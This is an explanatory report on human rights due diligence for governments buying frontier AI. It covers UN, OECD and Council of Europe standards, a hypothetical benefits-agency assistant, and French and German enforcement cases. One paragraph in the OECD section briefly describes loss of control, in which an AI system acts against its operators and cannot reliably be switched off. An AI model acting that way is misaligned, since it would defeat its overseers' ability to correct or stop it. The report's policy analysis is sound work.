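# Human rights due diligence as a model for governments procuring frontier AI

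## What is human rights due diligence, and what does a government buy when it buys frontier AI?

Human rights due diligence is a continuing process in which an organisation identifies, prevents, mitigates and accounts for harm to people that is linked to its activities and business relationships. The modern idea comes from the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), whose 31 principles the political scientist John Ruggie drew up after six years of research and consultation. The principles are not legally binding. Under them, states have a duty to protect people against abuse by businesses, businesses have a responsibility to respect human rights wherever they operate, and both should make remedies available to victims. A business uses due diligence to find out whether it respects rights in practice and to show others that it does. The process developed around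 supply chains for goods such as clothing and minerals, where the company that sells the product seldom employs the people most at risk.

Governments now buy frontier AI models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time, and some of the offices that use them decide who receives money or housing. Suppose a benefits agency wants an assistant to answer claimants' questions and summarise case files for staff. It buys the assistant from an integrator, a company that assembles software from other firms' components, and the integrator builds it on a model that a developer has trained. The assistant then gets a rule about part-time earnings wrong, staff rely on its summaries, and the agency stops payments to several hundred people entitled to them.

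Before the purchase, procurement staff would have run the usual vendor checks on the integrator's accounts, tax record, insurance, security certificates and references. Those checks protect the agency against a supplier that goes bankrupt or leaks its data, but an integrator could pass every one and still deliver the assistant that cut the claimants off. In its guidance on responsible business conduct, the OECD (2018), an organisation of mostly high-income countries, calls its approach to risk "outward-facing", meaning that the relevant risk is the likelihood of harm to people, the environment and society. According to the United Nations, a company may run both kinds of check in one system, provided that the system goes beyond the risks to the company itself. The two overlap, since a leak of claimants' medical records hurts both the agency and the claimants. But a wrongly stopped payment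 costs the agency very little, at least until somebody appeals, and it may leave the claimant unable to pay the rent.

### The due diligence cycle

The OECD divides the process into six steps, which it also applied to AI in guidance of February 2026. In the first step, an organisation embeds its commitments in policy and management. Senior leaders approve a public policy, assign responsibility for it, train staff and write their expectations into supplier contracts. Incentives matter as much as the text of the policy. The United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), an interpretive guide to the principles, gives the example of a construction company that rewards its staff purely for speed, which encourages them to harm the communities in their way. A benefits agency that judges its project manager only on the launch date has the same problem.

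The next step is to identify harm. The organisation surveys its activities and suppliers broadly, then examines in depth the areas where harm is most likely and most severe. It should consult the people who could be harmed, in this case claimants and the advisers who help them, and repeat the assessment before major changes and at intervals afterwards. A report to the UN Human Rights Council on technology companies observes that harm from digital products mostly appears in their use, so due diligence has to cover use as well as design and development. The benefits agency therefore has to examine both how the developer made the model and what its own staff do with the summaries, where much of the risk lies.

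In the third step, the organisation stops harmful activities, prevents future harm and mitigates what it cannot prevent. The OECD treats prevention as the primary goal. For example, the organisation could prevent harm by forbidding caseworkers to stop a payment based on a summary alone, and mitigate harm by setting up an emergency fund for people whose payments stop by mistake.

The fourth step, tracking, is to check whether the earlier steps worked. The organisation chooses indicators, collects complaints and feedback from affected people, and reassesses its suppliers. In goods supply chains, reassessment often means a social audit, an inspection of the workplace against a labour or human rights code. If an assessment finds no fire risk at a factory and the factory then burns, the OECD suggests that the buyer review how it assesses fire safety. By the same reasoning, an agency whose acceptance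 tests missed the earnings rule would have to change the tests as well as the assistant.

The fifth step is communication, in which the organisation has to publish enough for outsiders to judge whether its response was adequate, while respecting legitimate commercial secrets. The sixth is remedy for harm that has already occurred. In practice the steps overlap and inform one another. For example, a complaint made during the sixth step may reveal a risk missed in the second.

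### Cause, contribute and directly linked

What an organisation must do about a harm depends on how it is involved. It causes a harm when its own acts or omissions are enough to produce it. *A Human Rights Based Approach to Risk Mitigation*, a guide to generative AI from the sustainability consultancy BSR, gives the example of a security company that designs a surveillance tool and uses it on political dissidents. An organisation contributes to a harm when its conduct and that of others together produce it, or when it enables or encourages another party to cause it. If an organisation neither causes nor contributes to a harm, the harm may still be directly linked to its operations, products or services through a business relationship.

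Contribution has to be substantial. The OECD's factors for judging this are how far the organisation encouraged the harm, how far it could or should have foreseen it, and how far its actions reduced the risk. A retailer may contribute to excessive overtime in a factory if it sets a delivery date it knows the factory cannot meet and also restricts subcontracting. Merely doing business with the factory would not be enough. An agency would be in a similar position to the retailer if it made its integrator launch before the start of the benefit year, with no time to test the earnings rules.

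A direct link does not require a direct contract. In the OECD's example, children mine cobalt that reaches a manufacturer through a trader and a smelter. The manufacturer is directly linked to the child labour even if it has never dealt with the mine. *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance*, an article on the organisation's AI website, mentions low wages, long hours and psychological distress among the people who label and moderate AI training data. If the developer's model depends on such work, the benefits agency may be directly linked to it, even though the work is two or three contracts away.

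The stopped payments are harder to classify. The agency made the decisions, so on a plain reading it caused the harm, but one could argue that it only contributed, because its staff would have decided correctly without the faulty summaries. The integrator contributed if it never tested the assistant against the current rules. The developer may be only directly linked to the harm if it sold a general model with a clear warning about such errors, but it probably contributed if it knew of the weakness and marketed the model for benefits decisions anyway.

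An organisation that causes a harm must stop and remedy it. One that contributes to a harm must end its contribution, use its influence over the other parties to reduce what remains, and provide or cooperate in remedy. One that is only linked to a harm must use its influence, but it does not owe the victims a remedy, though it may choose to help. The OECD notes that an organisation's relationship to a harm can change with the steps it takes or fails to take. If an integrator hears about the wrong summaries in March and leaves the assistant unchanged until June, it becomes harder each week to argue that it is only linked to the harm.

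Ruggie wrote these categories for businesses. A public agency also has obligations under human rights law, and the United Nations holds that states keep those obligations when they hand a service over to a company. The agency can therefore use the categories to sort harms and choose responses, but not to reduce its obligations to its claimants.

### Severity, leverage and remedy

No organisation can deal with every harm at once, so it should address the most severe first. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches, and how hard it is to restore them to their previous position. A harm can count as severe on one of these alone. If the assistant gives 50,000 people the wrong opening hours for an office, while 300 people wrongly lose their housing payments, the agency should start with the 300. Back pay would return their money, but it would not return a home to someone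 whose landlord has already evicted them. In judging how hard a harm is to reverse, the United Nations counts compensation only to the extent that it can restore people's situation.

For human rights, severity takes precedence over likelihood, whereas a standard risk register lets a low probability offset a grave outcome. Benefits elsewhere do not offset harm either. The interpretive guide rejects any equivalent of a carbon offset, so an agency could not use faster payments for most claimants to make up for wrongly stopping payments to a few.

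Leverage is a buyer's ability to change the conduct of the party that causes the harm. It can come from contract terms, the buyer's share of the supplier's business, the promise of future orders, or the damage to the supplier's reputation if the buyer leaves. The benefits agency might be the integrator's largest customer but a negligible source of income for the developer. Buyers with little leverage can try to build more, for instance by agreeing on common requirements with the supplier's other customers. The best time to do so is before signing, because the contract often determines the buyer's influence for years.

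The United Nations warns that a supplier's contractual promise is less useful, both for preventing harm and as leverage, when the buyer has no reasonable evidence that the supplier is willing and able to keep it. If the integrator promises that the developer will investigate serious errors within five days, the agency should ask what the developer has agreed to.

If leverage fails, the buyer should consider ending the relationship, after weighing the harm that leaving might do. For example, if an agency switched off its assistant overnight, claimants might wait weeks for an answer. The hardest case is a crucial supplier, which provides something essential that has no reasonable alternative. A buyer may stay with such a supplier while it seeks change, but the more severe the abuse, the sooner it needs to see that change. While it stays, it must be able to show its efforts and must accept the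 consequences of the connection. The OECD adds that leverage often depends on a real possibility of leaving. A buyer that has made itself unable to leave has therefore given up some of its influence.

A remedy puts a harm right. It can be an apology, restored payments, compensation, a penalty, or a guarantee that the harm will not recur. The Guiding Principles set criteria for complaints procedures outside the courts. Among other things, the people who need a procedure must know about it and trust it, it must have clear stages with indicative time limits, and complainants must have reasonable access to the information and expertise they need. This last criterion is hard to meet when software is involved, because a claimant who does not know that an assistant summarised the file can hardly argue that the summary was wrong. B-Tech's *Access to remedy and the technology sector*, a paper from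 the UN human rights office's project on technology companies, points out that these companies can remedy some harms directly through their own complaints procedures. A developer could correct a fault in its model, for example, but only the agency or a court could reinstate a benefit.

### What the government buys

Public authorities can rarely choose a supplier freely, because the law generally requires a competition for larger purchases and lets losing bidders challenge the result. Officials first assess their needs by deciding what problem they want to solve, then write a specification. At the exclusion stage they turn away bidders with disqualifying records, such as a conviction for bribery. At the selection stage they check whether the remaining bidders have the money, staff and experience to do the work, and at the award stage they compare offers on price and quality. The contract then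 sets out what the vendor owes, and officials monitor delivery, changes and renewal until it ends. These terms are European, but American officials make similar checks using debarment lists and a finding that the bidder is "responsible".

Most ordinary vendor checks happen at the exclusion and selection stages. Human rights due diligence has to start earlier, when the agency defines its needs, and continue through monitoring after the contract is awarded. At the needs stage, the agency can most easily decide that the assistant will answer general questions and not use case files. Monitoring is necessary because the developer may replace the model halfway through a four-year contract, and the agency will then be using a model that was not tested at award.

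A government usually buys access to a model rather than a copy of it. A model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training, and most leading developers don't release the weights of their best models. The customer's software sends text to a data centre and gets text back. There are four common routes to a model, and they leave the buyer in quite different positions.

| Route | Who signs with the agency | The agency's tie to the developer | Who can change the model in use |
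|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access | The developer | A contract | The developer |
| Cloud reseller | A cloud provider or other reseller | Often only the developer's terms of use, passed on by the reseller | The developer, sometimes with the cloud provider |
| Product with the model inside | An integrator or software company | Usually none | The integrator, which chooses the model, and the developer, which updates it |
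| Downloadable weights | Nobody, or a contractor that installs and runs the model | A licence | Whoever runs the copy |

With downloadable weights, the agency controls when the model changes, and the developer cannot withdraw the agency's copy. The agency or its contractor also takes on work that a developer does for its hosted models, such as monitoring for misuse and maintaining safeguards. One company can hold several of the roles in the table. BSR's *Human Rights GenAI Value Chain Presentation* lists OpenAI as a supplier, a developer of foundation models and a deployer, so the same company may be the agency's vendor in one purchase and a distant supplier in the next.

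The benefits agency has taken the third route. Its only contract is with the integrator, which is therefore the vendor. The integrator has a contract with either the developer or a cloud provider that resells the model, probably on standard terms that it had little power to negotiate. The developer has its own contracts with data-labelling firms and data centres. To impose duties on companies beyond the integrator, the agency can use a flow-down clause, which obliges the vendor to impose the same duty on its subcontractors. The clause works only if the integrator can get the developer to accept it and the contract's definition of a subcontractor includes a company that sells access to a model on standard terms.

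For suppliers with which a buyer has no direct contract, the OECD recommends looking for control points, which are places in a supply chain where relatively few companies handle most of the material. Smelters are a control point for minerals, so a buyer can examine a smelter's own due diligence instead of visiting every mine. Frontier developers seem an obvious control point for the agency to question, because they are few and many integrators depend on them. The claimants have no contract with any of these companies. Their case is against the agency, under benefits law, and to answer it the agency may need an explanation from a developer that has no obligation to provide one.

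## What do international standards already ask of governments that buy AI?

Under international human rights law, the benefits agency is part of the state, so its obligations to claimants do not depend on its agreement with its integrator. The state must respect people's rights in its own dealings with them. According to the first of the UN Guiding Principles, it must also protect people against abuse by others, including companies, by taking appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress it. This duty to protect is a standard of conduct, so a state may breach it by failing to take those steps, but not merely because a company harms somebody.

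### Guiding Principles 4 to 6

Principles 4 to 6 cover companies that have a particular connection to the state. Under Principle 4, states should take additional steps to prevent abuse by companies that they own or control, or that they support substantially through bodies such as export credit agencies. Where appropriate, states should require these companies to carry out human rights due diligence. Selling to a government does not by itself bring a developer under Principle 4, but relying on large state loans or guarantees might.

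Under Principle 5, a state should exercise adequate oversight when it contracts with a company to provide services that may affect human rights. According to the official commentary, this includes stating its expectations in the contract and providing for independent monitoring. The principle would clearly apply if the benefits agency closed its telephone lines and paid the integrator to deal with claimants. It is less clear that it applies when the agency buys a tool for its own caseworkers.

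Principle 6 covers every commercial transaction, including the purchase of frontier AI, and has the weakest wording of the three. States should "promote respect for human rights" by the companies they do business with. The commentary describes procurement as a unique opportunity to do this, including through contract terms, but with due regard to the state's other legal obligations. Those would include the procurement and trade rules that limit what a buyer may demand of bidders. An agency that buys AI for its own staff may therefore have only a duty to "promote" good conduct by the vendor, although it remains fully responsible for its own decisions.

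### The UN Working Group's study of AI procurement

*Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, applies these principles to governments and companies that buy AI without developing it. The Working Group, a panel of independent experts that reports to the UN Human Rights Council, drew on written submissions from more than 75 states, businesses, civil society organisations and academics, as well as interviews and consultations. It did not sample contracts or measure how common each problem is, so its statement that AI procurement "often" lacks transparency is not based on a measured rate.

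The group found that buyers are in a weak position. Only a few large companies design and develop AI, so buyers have limited choice and are often locked in to one vendor, although open-source models have begun to widen the choice. Buyers know less than vendors about how AI works and what it produces, have little time to question vendors' claims, and lack expertise in human rights law. They also focus on the system's benefits and give little attention to harms further up the supply chain, such as the exploitation of workers.

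In *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*, the procurement law scholar Sanchez-Graells (2025) concludes from these findings that procurement cannot regulate AI effectively unless the state has enough capacity. He argues for slower adoption because governments are meanwhile accumulating systems that nobody has checked for the relevant risks. Once the benefits agency's caseworkers depend on the assistant's summaries, for example, switching it off may also harm claimants, so the agency has fewer options if it checks the assistant two years late.

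The Working Group observed that governments tend to publish information about AI in low-risk sectors but deploy it in defence and intelligence with little or no transparency. Even the European Union's AI Act exempts law enforcement and migration authorities from publishing their high-risk uses in a public database. Some governments have tried to improve purchasing with standard tender documents. The EU has drafted model contract clauses, and Chile asks suppliers in its standard terms for statistical measures of fairness, further data protection measures and analyses of bias.

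The group recommends that states carry out due diligence throughout the life of an AI system and require it of others. It also wants states to give procurement officials specific guidance, arrange independent oversight, and require clear documentation of a system's capabilities, limitations and data sources. States should register their systems publicly and notify people when a system affects their rights. For the claimants, the most useful recommendation may be to shift the burden of proof to businesses and public authorities. The agency would then have to show that a summary the claimant never saw had not misled a caseworker.

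The group wants states to prohibit systems that cannot comply with human rights standards, which would rule out buying them. It also calls for international red lines against uses such as mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing and remote real-time facial recognition.

However, the study is mainly about narrow AI, systems built for a specific task or domain, and Chile's fairness measures suit such systems better than general ones. An auditor can compare how often a credit-scoring model approves men and women, but the benefits assistant produces prose, so the auditor would first have to decide what counts as an unfair summary. Red lines are also harder to apply to a general model, which could summarise benefit files in one office and sort dissidents' messages in another. The buyer could not recognise a prohibited system by inspecting it, so it would have to control how the model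 is used.

The study also does not directly cover development, which includes how a developer tests for dangerous capabilities and protects its model weights. The group notes that human rights duties apply at every stage of an AI system's life, but it refers readers to B-Tech for the responsibilities of technology companies. A procurement official who followed all the study's recommendations would still have no list of questions to ask about the developer's safety practices.

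### The UN human rights office's 2026 study

In July 2025 the Human Rights Council adopted without a vote the resolution *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025), which led to a further study that the UN human rights office published on 18 June 2026. The study covers what states must do when they design, develop, buy, sell or operate AI, so it fills the gap the Working Group left on development. It also treats due diligence as a legal obligation of states, whereas the Guiding Principles mostly use the term for a responsibility of companies.

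García Salamanca's *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, a legal commentary from the University of Valladolid, explains where the office finds this obligation. The office starts with older cases between states. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, the tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter that damaged land in the United States. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known of mines in its waters and did not warn passing ships. The office then draws on a 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights requires risk assessment based on the best available science, independent monitoring and access to remedy.

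A state's obligation arises when it knows or ought to know of a risk. Researchers have documented biased outcomes and automation errors for years, so a government can hardly say it was unaware of them. If the benefits agency never tested its assistant against the earnings rules, it could not defend itself by saying nobody had warned it about those particular rules.

The office argues that AI calls for more care than older technology because its workings are opaque, it relies on large amounts of personal data, its supply chains cross many jurisdictions, and even a small error rate can affect many people when it is used across a whole population. For example, if the assistant misread one file in 200 and the agency handled 400,000 files a year, 2,000 claimants would have a faulty summary each year.

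The office found that many jurisdictions require public authorities to assess the impact of their actions in general, but have no binding standards for buying privately developed AI. According to a summary by the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, the office wants such purchases to include independent human rights impact assessments, transparency, continuing monitoring, and contract terms that secure accountability. An independent assessment would matter for the benefits agency because the officials who chose the assistant also want it to launch on time. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* reports that the office also recommends that states publish these assessments and let people contest AI-assisted decisions and obtain human review.

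The office applies the precautionary principle to law enforcement, border management, migration, welfare administration and military uses, where AI may affect access to services and, in some cases, people's lives. Its strictest recommendation is that a state should not deploy a system in these areas, or should prohibit the use altogether, if it cannot effectively mitigate the risks. In 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then the high commissioner, had already called for a moratorium on selling and using AI that seriously endangers human rights until adequate safeguards existed, as Computer Weekly reported in *UN human rights chief calls for moratorium on AI technologies*.

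García Salamanca reads the test more broadly and includes risks that a state cannot adequately assess. This matters for frontier AI because a welfare agency, for example, might mitigate known errors by having a caseworker check each file, yet be unable to assess how the model will behave after the developer's next update. On the broader reading, a developer's refusal to provide information could itself be a reason not to buy. He thinks the principle in effect requires the state to show that deployment is safe. But the state would usually be judging its own evidence, and a defence ministry that wants a classified system has an interest in finding the mitigation effective. He also points out that the office proposes no binding mechanism for states that are unwilling or unable to comply, and ends by offering them its advisory services.

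### The OECD's guidance for AI companies

The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* of February 2026 covers development in more detail, but it addresses companies. It divides them into those that supply inputs such as data, computing power and capital, those that design, develop, deploy or operate AI systems, and those that use AI in their own operations, products or services. Policymakers and regulators are a secondary audience, who may find the guidance useful when they write standards. The benefits agency uses AI much as companies in the third group do and could follow the advice for them, but the OECD does not ask it to.

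The first step, embedding policies, is the same for all three groups. Companies should set thresholds for low, medium and high risk, create channels for whistleblowers, and plan how to retire a system safely. They should also screen suppliers and customers before doing business with them.

At the second step, identifying harm, the OECD expects a developer to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The developer should also consider theft of the model, misuse inside the company, and harm from the interaction of systems that are harmless separately. A user should list all the AI it uses and question developers whose systems appear high-risk. It should ask which standards the developer has committed to, which risks it found and how it ranked them, what it has done about them and on what timeline, how it tracks the results, and whether it contributes to remedy. If the answers lack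 detail, the user can consult academic studies, reports by non-governmental organisations or safety ratings while it continues to press the developer. A procurement official could use these questions almost unchanged, although the answers would give only the developer's own account.

The OECD guidance ranks risks by severity and likelihood together, whereas the Guiding Principles put severity first. If one risk is severe but unlikely and another is mild but frequent, the OECD expects a company to monitor both and be ready to respond to whichever it considers more significant at the time. A developer could therefore rank a small chance of catastrophe below a common nuisance and still claim to follow the guidance, if it could defend its reasons.

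For the third step, preventing and mitigating harm, the OECD suggests that a developer train a smaller model if it is not confident that it can train a safe one at the planned scale. The developer should also secure the weights, have testers attack the system to find weaknesses, and consider releasing the system in stages. When severe harm is imminent or occurring, it should stop development and deployment until it can manage the risk. Users should consult their workers and, where technically feasible, run their own tests. They should also use their leverage over developers, but the OECD concedes that leaving a developer of general-purpose models may be difficult or impossible because there are so few. A user that cannot leave should keep monitoring the developer and revisit its decision when circumstances change.

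The remaining steps again apply to all companies, which should document their tests, share information about incidents, periodically reassess their business relationships, publish what they have done and help remedy harm. The OECD does not expect companies to disclose proprietary code or datasets unless the law requires it. The Working Group's advice to companies that buy AI says algorithmic transparency should take precedence over trade secrets, especially where the risk to human rights is high. A vendor that wanted to withhold documents and a buyer that wanted to see them could therefore each cite an international standard.

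A developer that follows the guidance will also examine the government that wants to buy its model. The OECD lists the type of user among the facts that make a system riskier, and its examples include courts, law enforcement and intelligence agencies. The developer may restrict certain uses or decline to work with a customer who is likely to misuse its system, even if the customer is a ministry.

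The OECD guidance covers catastrophic misuse, but in little detail. Its list of high-risk uses begins with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including the possibility that AI makes weapons easier to develop. Securing model weights and having checks on insiders would reduce these risks. But the OECD does not define which capabilities are too dangerous to release, and leaves each company to set its own thresholds.

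Its steps for identifying and preventing harm do not mention loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. Some of the measures would still help, such as alignment techniques, which are meant to make a system pursue the goals its developers intend, and mechanisms to deactivate a system that behaves unexpectedly. However, deactivation works only if the operator notices the behaviour and can still switch the system off, which would be in doubt in a loss of control.

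The OECD calls its approach "risk-agnostic" and hopes this will keep the guidance from becoming outdated. OECD Watch, which represents civil society at the OECD, considers it a serious gap that the guidance does not list the harms of AI and illustrate them in detail. The OECD's trade union advisory committee made a similar complaint about labour rights, as Petterson reports in *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The criticism is slightly too strong, because the OECD does list high-risk uses and give examples of severe harm, though a list of uses does not show a company how to address each harm.

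More importantly for procurement, OECD Watch also faults the OECD for not addressing governments as users of AI, and as potential misusers in repressive regimes. One of the OECD's examples of harm is a government welfare service in which biased recommendations cancel financial aid for thousands of families. The guidance has advice for the company that built such a system, but none for the welfare office. OECD Watch still finds the guidance useful, particularly for its emphasis on consulting affected people at every step.

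### Which texts bind a government buyer?

The Council of Europe's convention is the only treaty among the texts that deal specifically with AI, and states outside Europe can also join it. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the European Union.

| Text | Addressed to | Legal force | Security and military uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding Principles 4 to 6 | States | Not binding in themselves, but based on existing human rights duties | No exemption |
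| UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, 2025 | Mainly states and companies that buy AI | Recommendations | Criticises secrecy in defence and intelligence |
| UN human rights office, 2026 | States | Recommendations, based on duties the office considers binding | High-risk, so states should refrain if they cannot mitigate the risks |
| OECD, 2026 | Companies | Voluntary | Security agencies are a type of user for developers to consider |
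| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | Binding | Defence is outside its scope, and states may exempt national security |

The Working Group describes the treaty, a 2024 framework convention, as the first legally binding international instrument in the field. States that join must ensure that activities throughout an AI system's life are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty applies to public authorities and to private actors acting on their behalf. Each state decides how far, if at all, to apply its measures to other private actors.

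In a state that has ratified it, the convention would cover the benefits agency's use of its assistant. It would probably also cover the integrator if the integrator ran the service for the agency. A developer that sells access to its model on standard terms is probably not acting on the agency's behalf, so whether the convention covered its practices would depend on what the state had chosen to do about private companies.

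The convention's security exemptions are broad. Under Article 3, a state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. Matters of national defence are outside the convention. A defence ministry could therefore buy the same model as the benefits agency without any duty under the convention to assess its effects. The UN human rights office, by contrast, includes military applications among the uses that most need precaution. The ministry is still bound by the state's general human rights treaties, but no binding international rules written for AI define an adequate assessment for it.

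The OECD's guidance is voluntary, but governments have committed to promote the guidelines for multinational companies on which it is based. Their National Contact Points consider complaints that a company has not observed those guidelines. A claimant might use this procedure against a multinational developer, but it is not designed for complaints about the agency buying the AI. The OECD also notes that governments increasingly write the guidelines' due diligence expectations into law, where regulators and courts can enforce them.

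## What happened when due diligence laws were enforced?

Due diligence laws differ most in who has to act when a company neglects its duties. In France, the people harmed have to go to court, usually with help from a union or a campaign group. In Germany, a regulator can investigate on its own initiative. In the United States, a law on forced labour in Xinjiang, a region of north-west China, lets customs officers hold goods at the border until the importer accounts for where the goods came from.

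| | France | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts a case | Affected people, unions or campaign groups | The regulator, sometimes after a complaint | Customs officers |
| Who must prove what | Claimants must prove fault, harm and a causal link | The regulator must establish a breach | The importer must show that the goods are free of forced labour or outside the law |
| What the company risks | A court order or damages | An order or a fine | Losing access to the US market for the shipment |

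### France: claims in court

France's 2017 duty of vigilance law applies to companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, counting those of their subsidiaries. Each company must publish and carry out a vigilance plan to prevent serious harm to human rights, health and safety, and the environment. The plan must cover the companies it controls, and the subcontractors and suppliers with which it has an established relationship. It must include a risk map that identifies and ranks the likely harms, and explain how the company assesses its subsidiaries and suppliers, reduces the risks, receives warnings and monitors the results. The law did not create a regulator, so a plan may go unexamined until someone challenges it.

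The postal group La Poste lost an early challenge of this kind. In December 2023 the Paris Judicial Court, ruling on a claim by the union SUD PTT, ordered the group to improve its plan, and the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the order in June 2025. La Poste had to produce a risk map that properly identified, analysed and ranked its risks, and then assess its subcontractors against that map. It also had to consult unions about its alert mechanism and publish a working monitoring system. The court left the choice of specific protective measures to the company. *The Yves Rocher Judgment*, a legal commentary by Bright, da Graça Pires and Jouen, explains that the two rulings made the risk map the basis of the plan. A map that lists only broad categories of harm doesn't show the company which subcontractors to inspect first.

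In the March 2026 judgment against the cosmetics company Yves Rocher, the court went further and awarded damages under the law for the first time. The company had bought a majority stake in a Turkish manufacturer in 2012. In January 2018 the union Petrol-İş began organising at the manufacturer's factory near Istanbul, and within a few months 157 of the 379 workers had joined. The manufacturer contested the union's right to represent them and dismissed 132 employees, many of whom had taken part in the campaign. More dismissals followed until mid-2019. Two campaign groups, the union and eventually 81 former employees sued the French parent company.

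Yves Rocher argued that Turkish law applied, since European rules normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurs. The court disagreed, holding that preventing serious abuses linked to French multinationals is a fundamental interest of France. It also found the case closely enough connected to France because the parent company took the relevant decisions there. A French company therefore cannot avoid the law merely because the victims live abroad.

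The court found fault with the company's plans for 2017 and 2018, which dealt with suppliers and subcontractors but left out risks in its own subsidiaries. It did not expect the company to prevent every harm. The company replied that it had started with the parts of its business it controlled less. According to the court, a company may set priorities, but only with a transparent method that weighs the gravity and likelihood of risks across everything the law covers, and it may not leave out a whole category. The company's code of conduct did not make up for the gap. Nor did the steps it took after the dismissals, because the fault arose when it drew up the plan.

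The claimants also had to link the faulty plan to the dismissals. France's Constitutional Council had said in 2017 that liability requires a direct causal link, and Yves Rocher pointed out that local managers had dismissed the workers. It argued that a better plan would at most have made the dismissals less likely. The court looked instead at what the parent company had known and could have done. Auditors had warned before the 2012 purchase that Turkish companies tended to obstruct unions, and international bodies had documented restrictions on union rights there. After the first dismissals, the company commissioned another audit, changed the local management and took part in negotiations that led to a settlement. The court concluded that the company had the power to intervene and could have done so earlier.

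Bright and colleagues report substantial criticism of this reasoning from legal scholars. It comes close to presuming causation whenever due diligence is deficient, and it treats later corrections as evidence that earlier prevention was possible. The second objection seems strong here because dismissals continued into mid-2019, about a year after the parent company stepped in. An entry in a risk map might therefore not have stopped them in 2018. However, pressure on local managers might have worked better before the dispute began.

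Only six of the 81 former employees received damages. The court turned away 72 because they had joined a settlement in March 2019 that covered all claims arising from their employment, including their dismissal. They gave up those claims a year before anyone formally accused the parent company of neglecting its plan. Of the other nine, one had already won a case in Turkey and two had not shown any harm beyond what had already been put right. The remaining six received €8,000 each, nearly eight years after the first dismissals. Of this, €5,000 was for the violation of their freedom of association and €3,000 was for economic loss. The union received €40,000.

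The claimants still had the burden of proof, although the court's view of causation made it lighter. They could rely on witness statements, findings by the Turkish labour authorities and the company's own documents. Their claims about workplace safety and discrimination against women failed for lack of objective evidence. People who lost money because of an AI benefits assistant would probably start with less evidence, since no inspector would have visited the developer and they would not have its test records.

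A further judgment, on the oil company TotalEnergies in June 2026, is under appeal, so French case law on vigilance plans remains unsettled.

### Germany: a regulator

Germany's Supply Chain Due Diligence Act took effect in 2023 and now covers about 5,200 companies, generally those with at least 1,000 employees in Germany. The regulator, the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA), can demand documents, enter premises, order changes and impose fines. A large enough fine can bar a company from public contracts. In principle, this should serve victims better than the French system, because BAFA can act without waiting for a dismissed worker to find a lawyer.

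But BAFA now has far fewer people working on the law than its budget provides for. In July 2026 its supply chain department had 101 posts, but only 40 people were working on the law, according to the federal government's answer to questions from the Greens in parliament, *Personalausstattung des Bundesamts für Wirtschaft und Ausfuhrkontrolle beim Vollzug des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2026). Another 43 were temporarily doing other jobs, including 19 who handled subsidies for electric cars. In August 2025 the department still had 84 people available, according to an earlier answer (Bundesregierung, 2025).

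The government maintains that BAFA fully meets its legal duties. However, *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck*, a report by the German public broadcaster ZDF, quotes an internal letter in which the economics ministry welcomed the department's staff being used elsewhere. By August 2026, only 38 people were still working on supply chain checks, and two people were running all eight of the department's units.

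BAFA estimated that it could carry out about 1,100 checks on companies' risk analyses and policy statements in 2025, but it opened 308. The earlier government answer gives 468 checks for 2025, but that figure appears to include risk-based checks on other subjects. In 2026 BAFA gave new checks of this kind a low priority because the ministry had not yet settled the plan for the year. Between January and May it opened only 13 checks on its own initiative, all prompted by tips.

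BAFA did finish many older cases in the same five months, closing 164 risk-based checks. Of these, 103 ended with official advice to the company and 14, about one in twelve, with a finding that the company had broken the law. For 2024, BAFA had concluded that most companies it checked carried out their duties well or very well. These results are better evidence of companies' procedures than of conditions at their suppliers. By October 2025, BAFA had never used its power to enter a company's premises or examined any of the 1,437 reports companies had filed under the law.

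Complaints could have provided evidence that company documents leave out, but 76% of the 557 that BAFA had received by September 2025 had nothing to do with the law's duties or concerned companies outside its scope. Of the 557 complaints, 282 were formal applications from people who said a breach had violated their own rights or was about to, and the rest were tips. BAFA had closed 230 of the applications. About 170 applications came from Germany, compared with one each from Bangladesh and Pakistan, both large textile exporters.

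Workers abroad, such as a machinist sewing in Dhaka, may not know that they are producing for a company the law covers, because companies do not have to disclose their suppliers and BAFA does not publish a list of covered companies. BAFA also has to know who an applicant is, which may deter people who fear reprisals, although it can black out parts of the file. The government denies that workers lack effective access and points to its information in several languages. But among affected people whose complaints fell under the law, 53 had visible help from a union or non-governmental organisation and 13 did not.

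BAFA has imposed no formal sanctions over the complaints it took up. By the end of August 2025 it had opened investigations into 74 complaints and closed 46 without issuing an order, a fine or a warning. From January to 25 June 2026 it received 137 more applications and began 85 checks, but closed only three. It closed one with advice to the company, rejected another and discontinued the third.

On 26 September 2025 the economics ministry, with the labour ministry's agreement, instructed BAFA to stop examining company reports and to impose fines only for serious allegations. Jones Day's *German Regulator Adjusts Enforcement Practice Regarding the German Supply Chain Act* notes that BAFA changed its practice on 1 October. Parliament had not yet passed the amendment that the instruction anticipated. The government uses "serious" to mean that someone's protected right has actually been violated.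 A company that left its subsidiaries out of its risk analysis would therefore escape a fine until harm occurred. In the La Poste case, by contrast, the French courts ordered a better plan without requiring the union to prove a particular injury.

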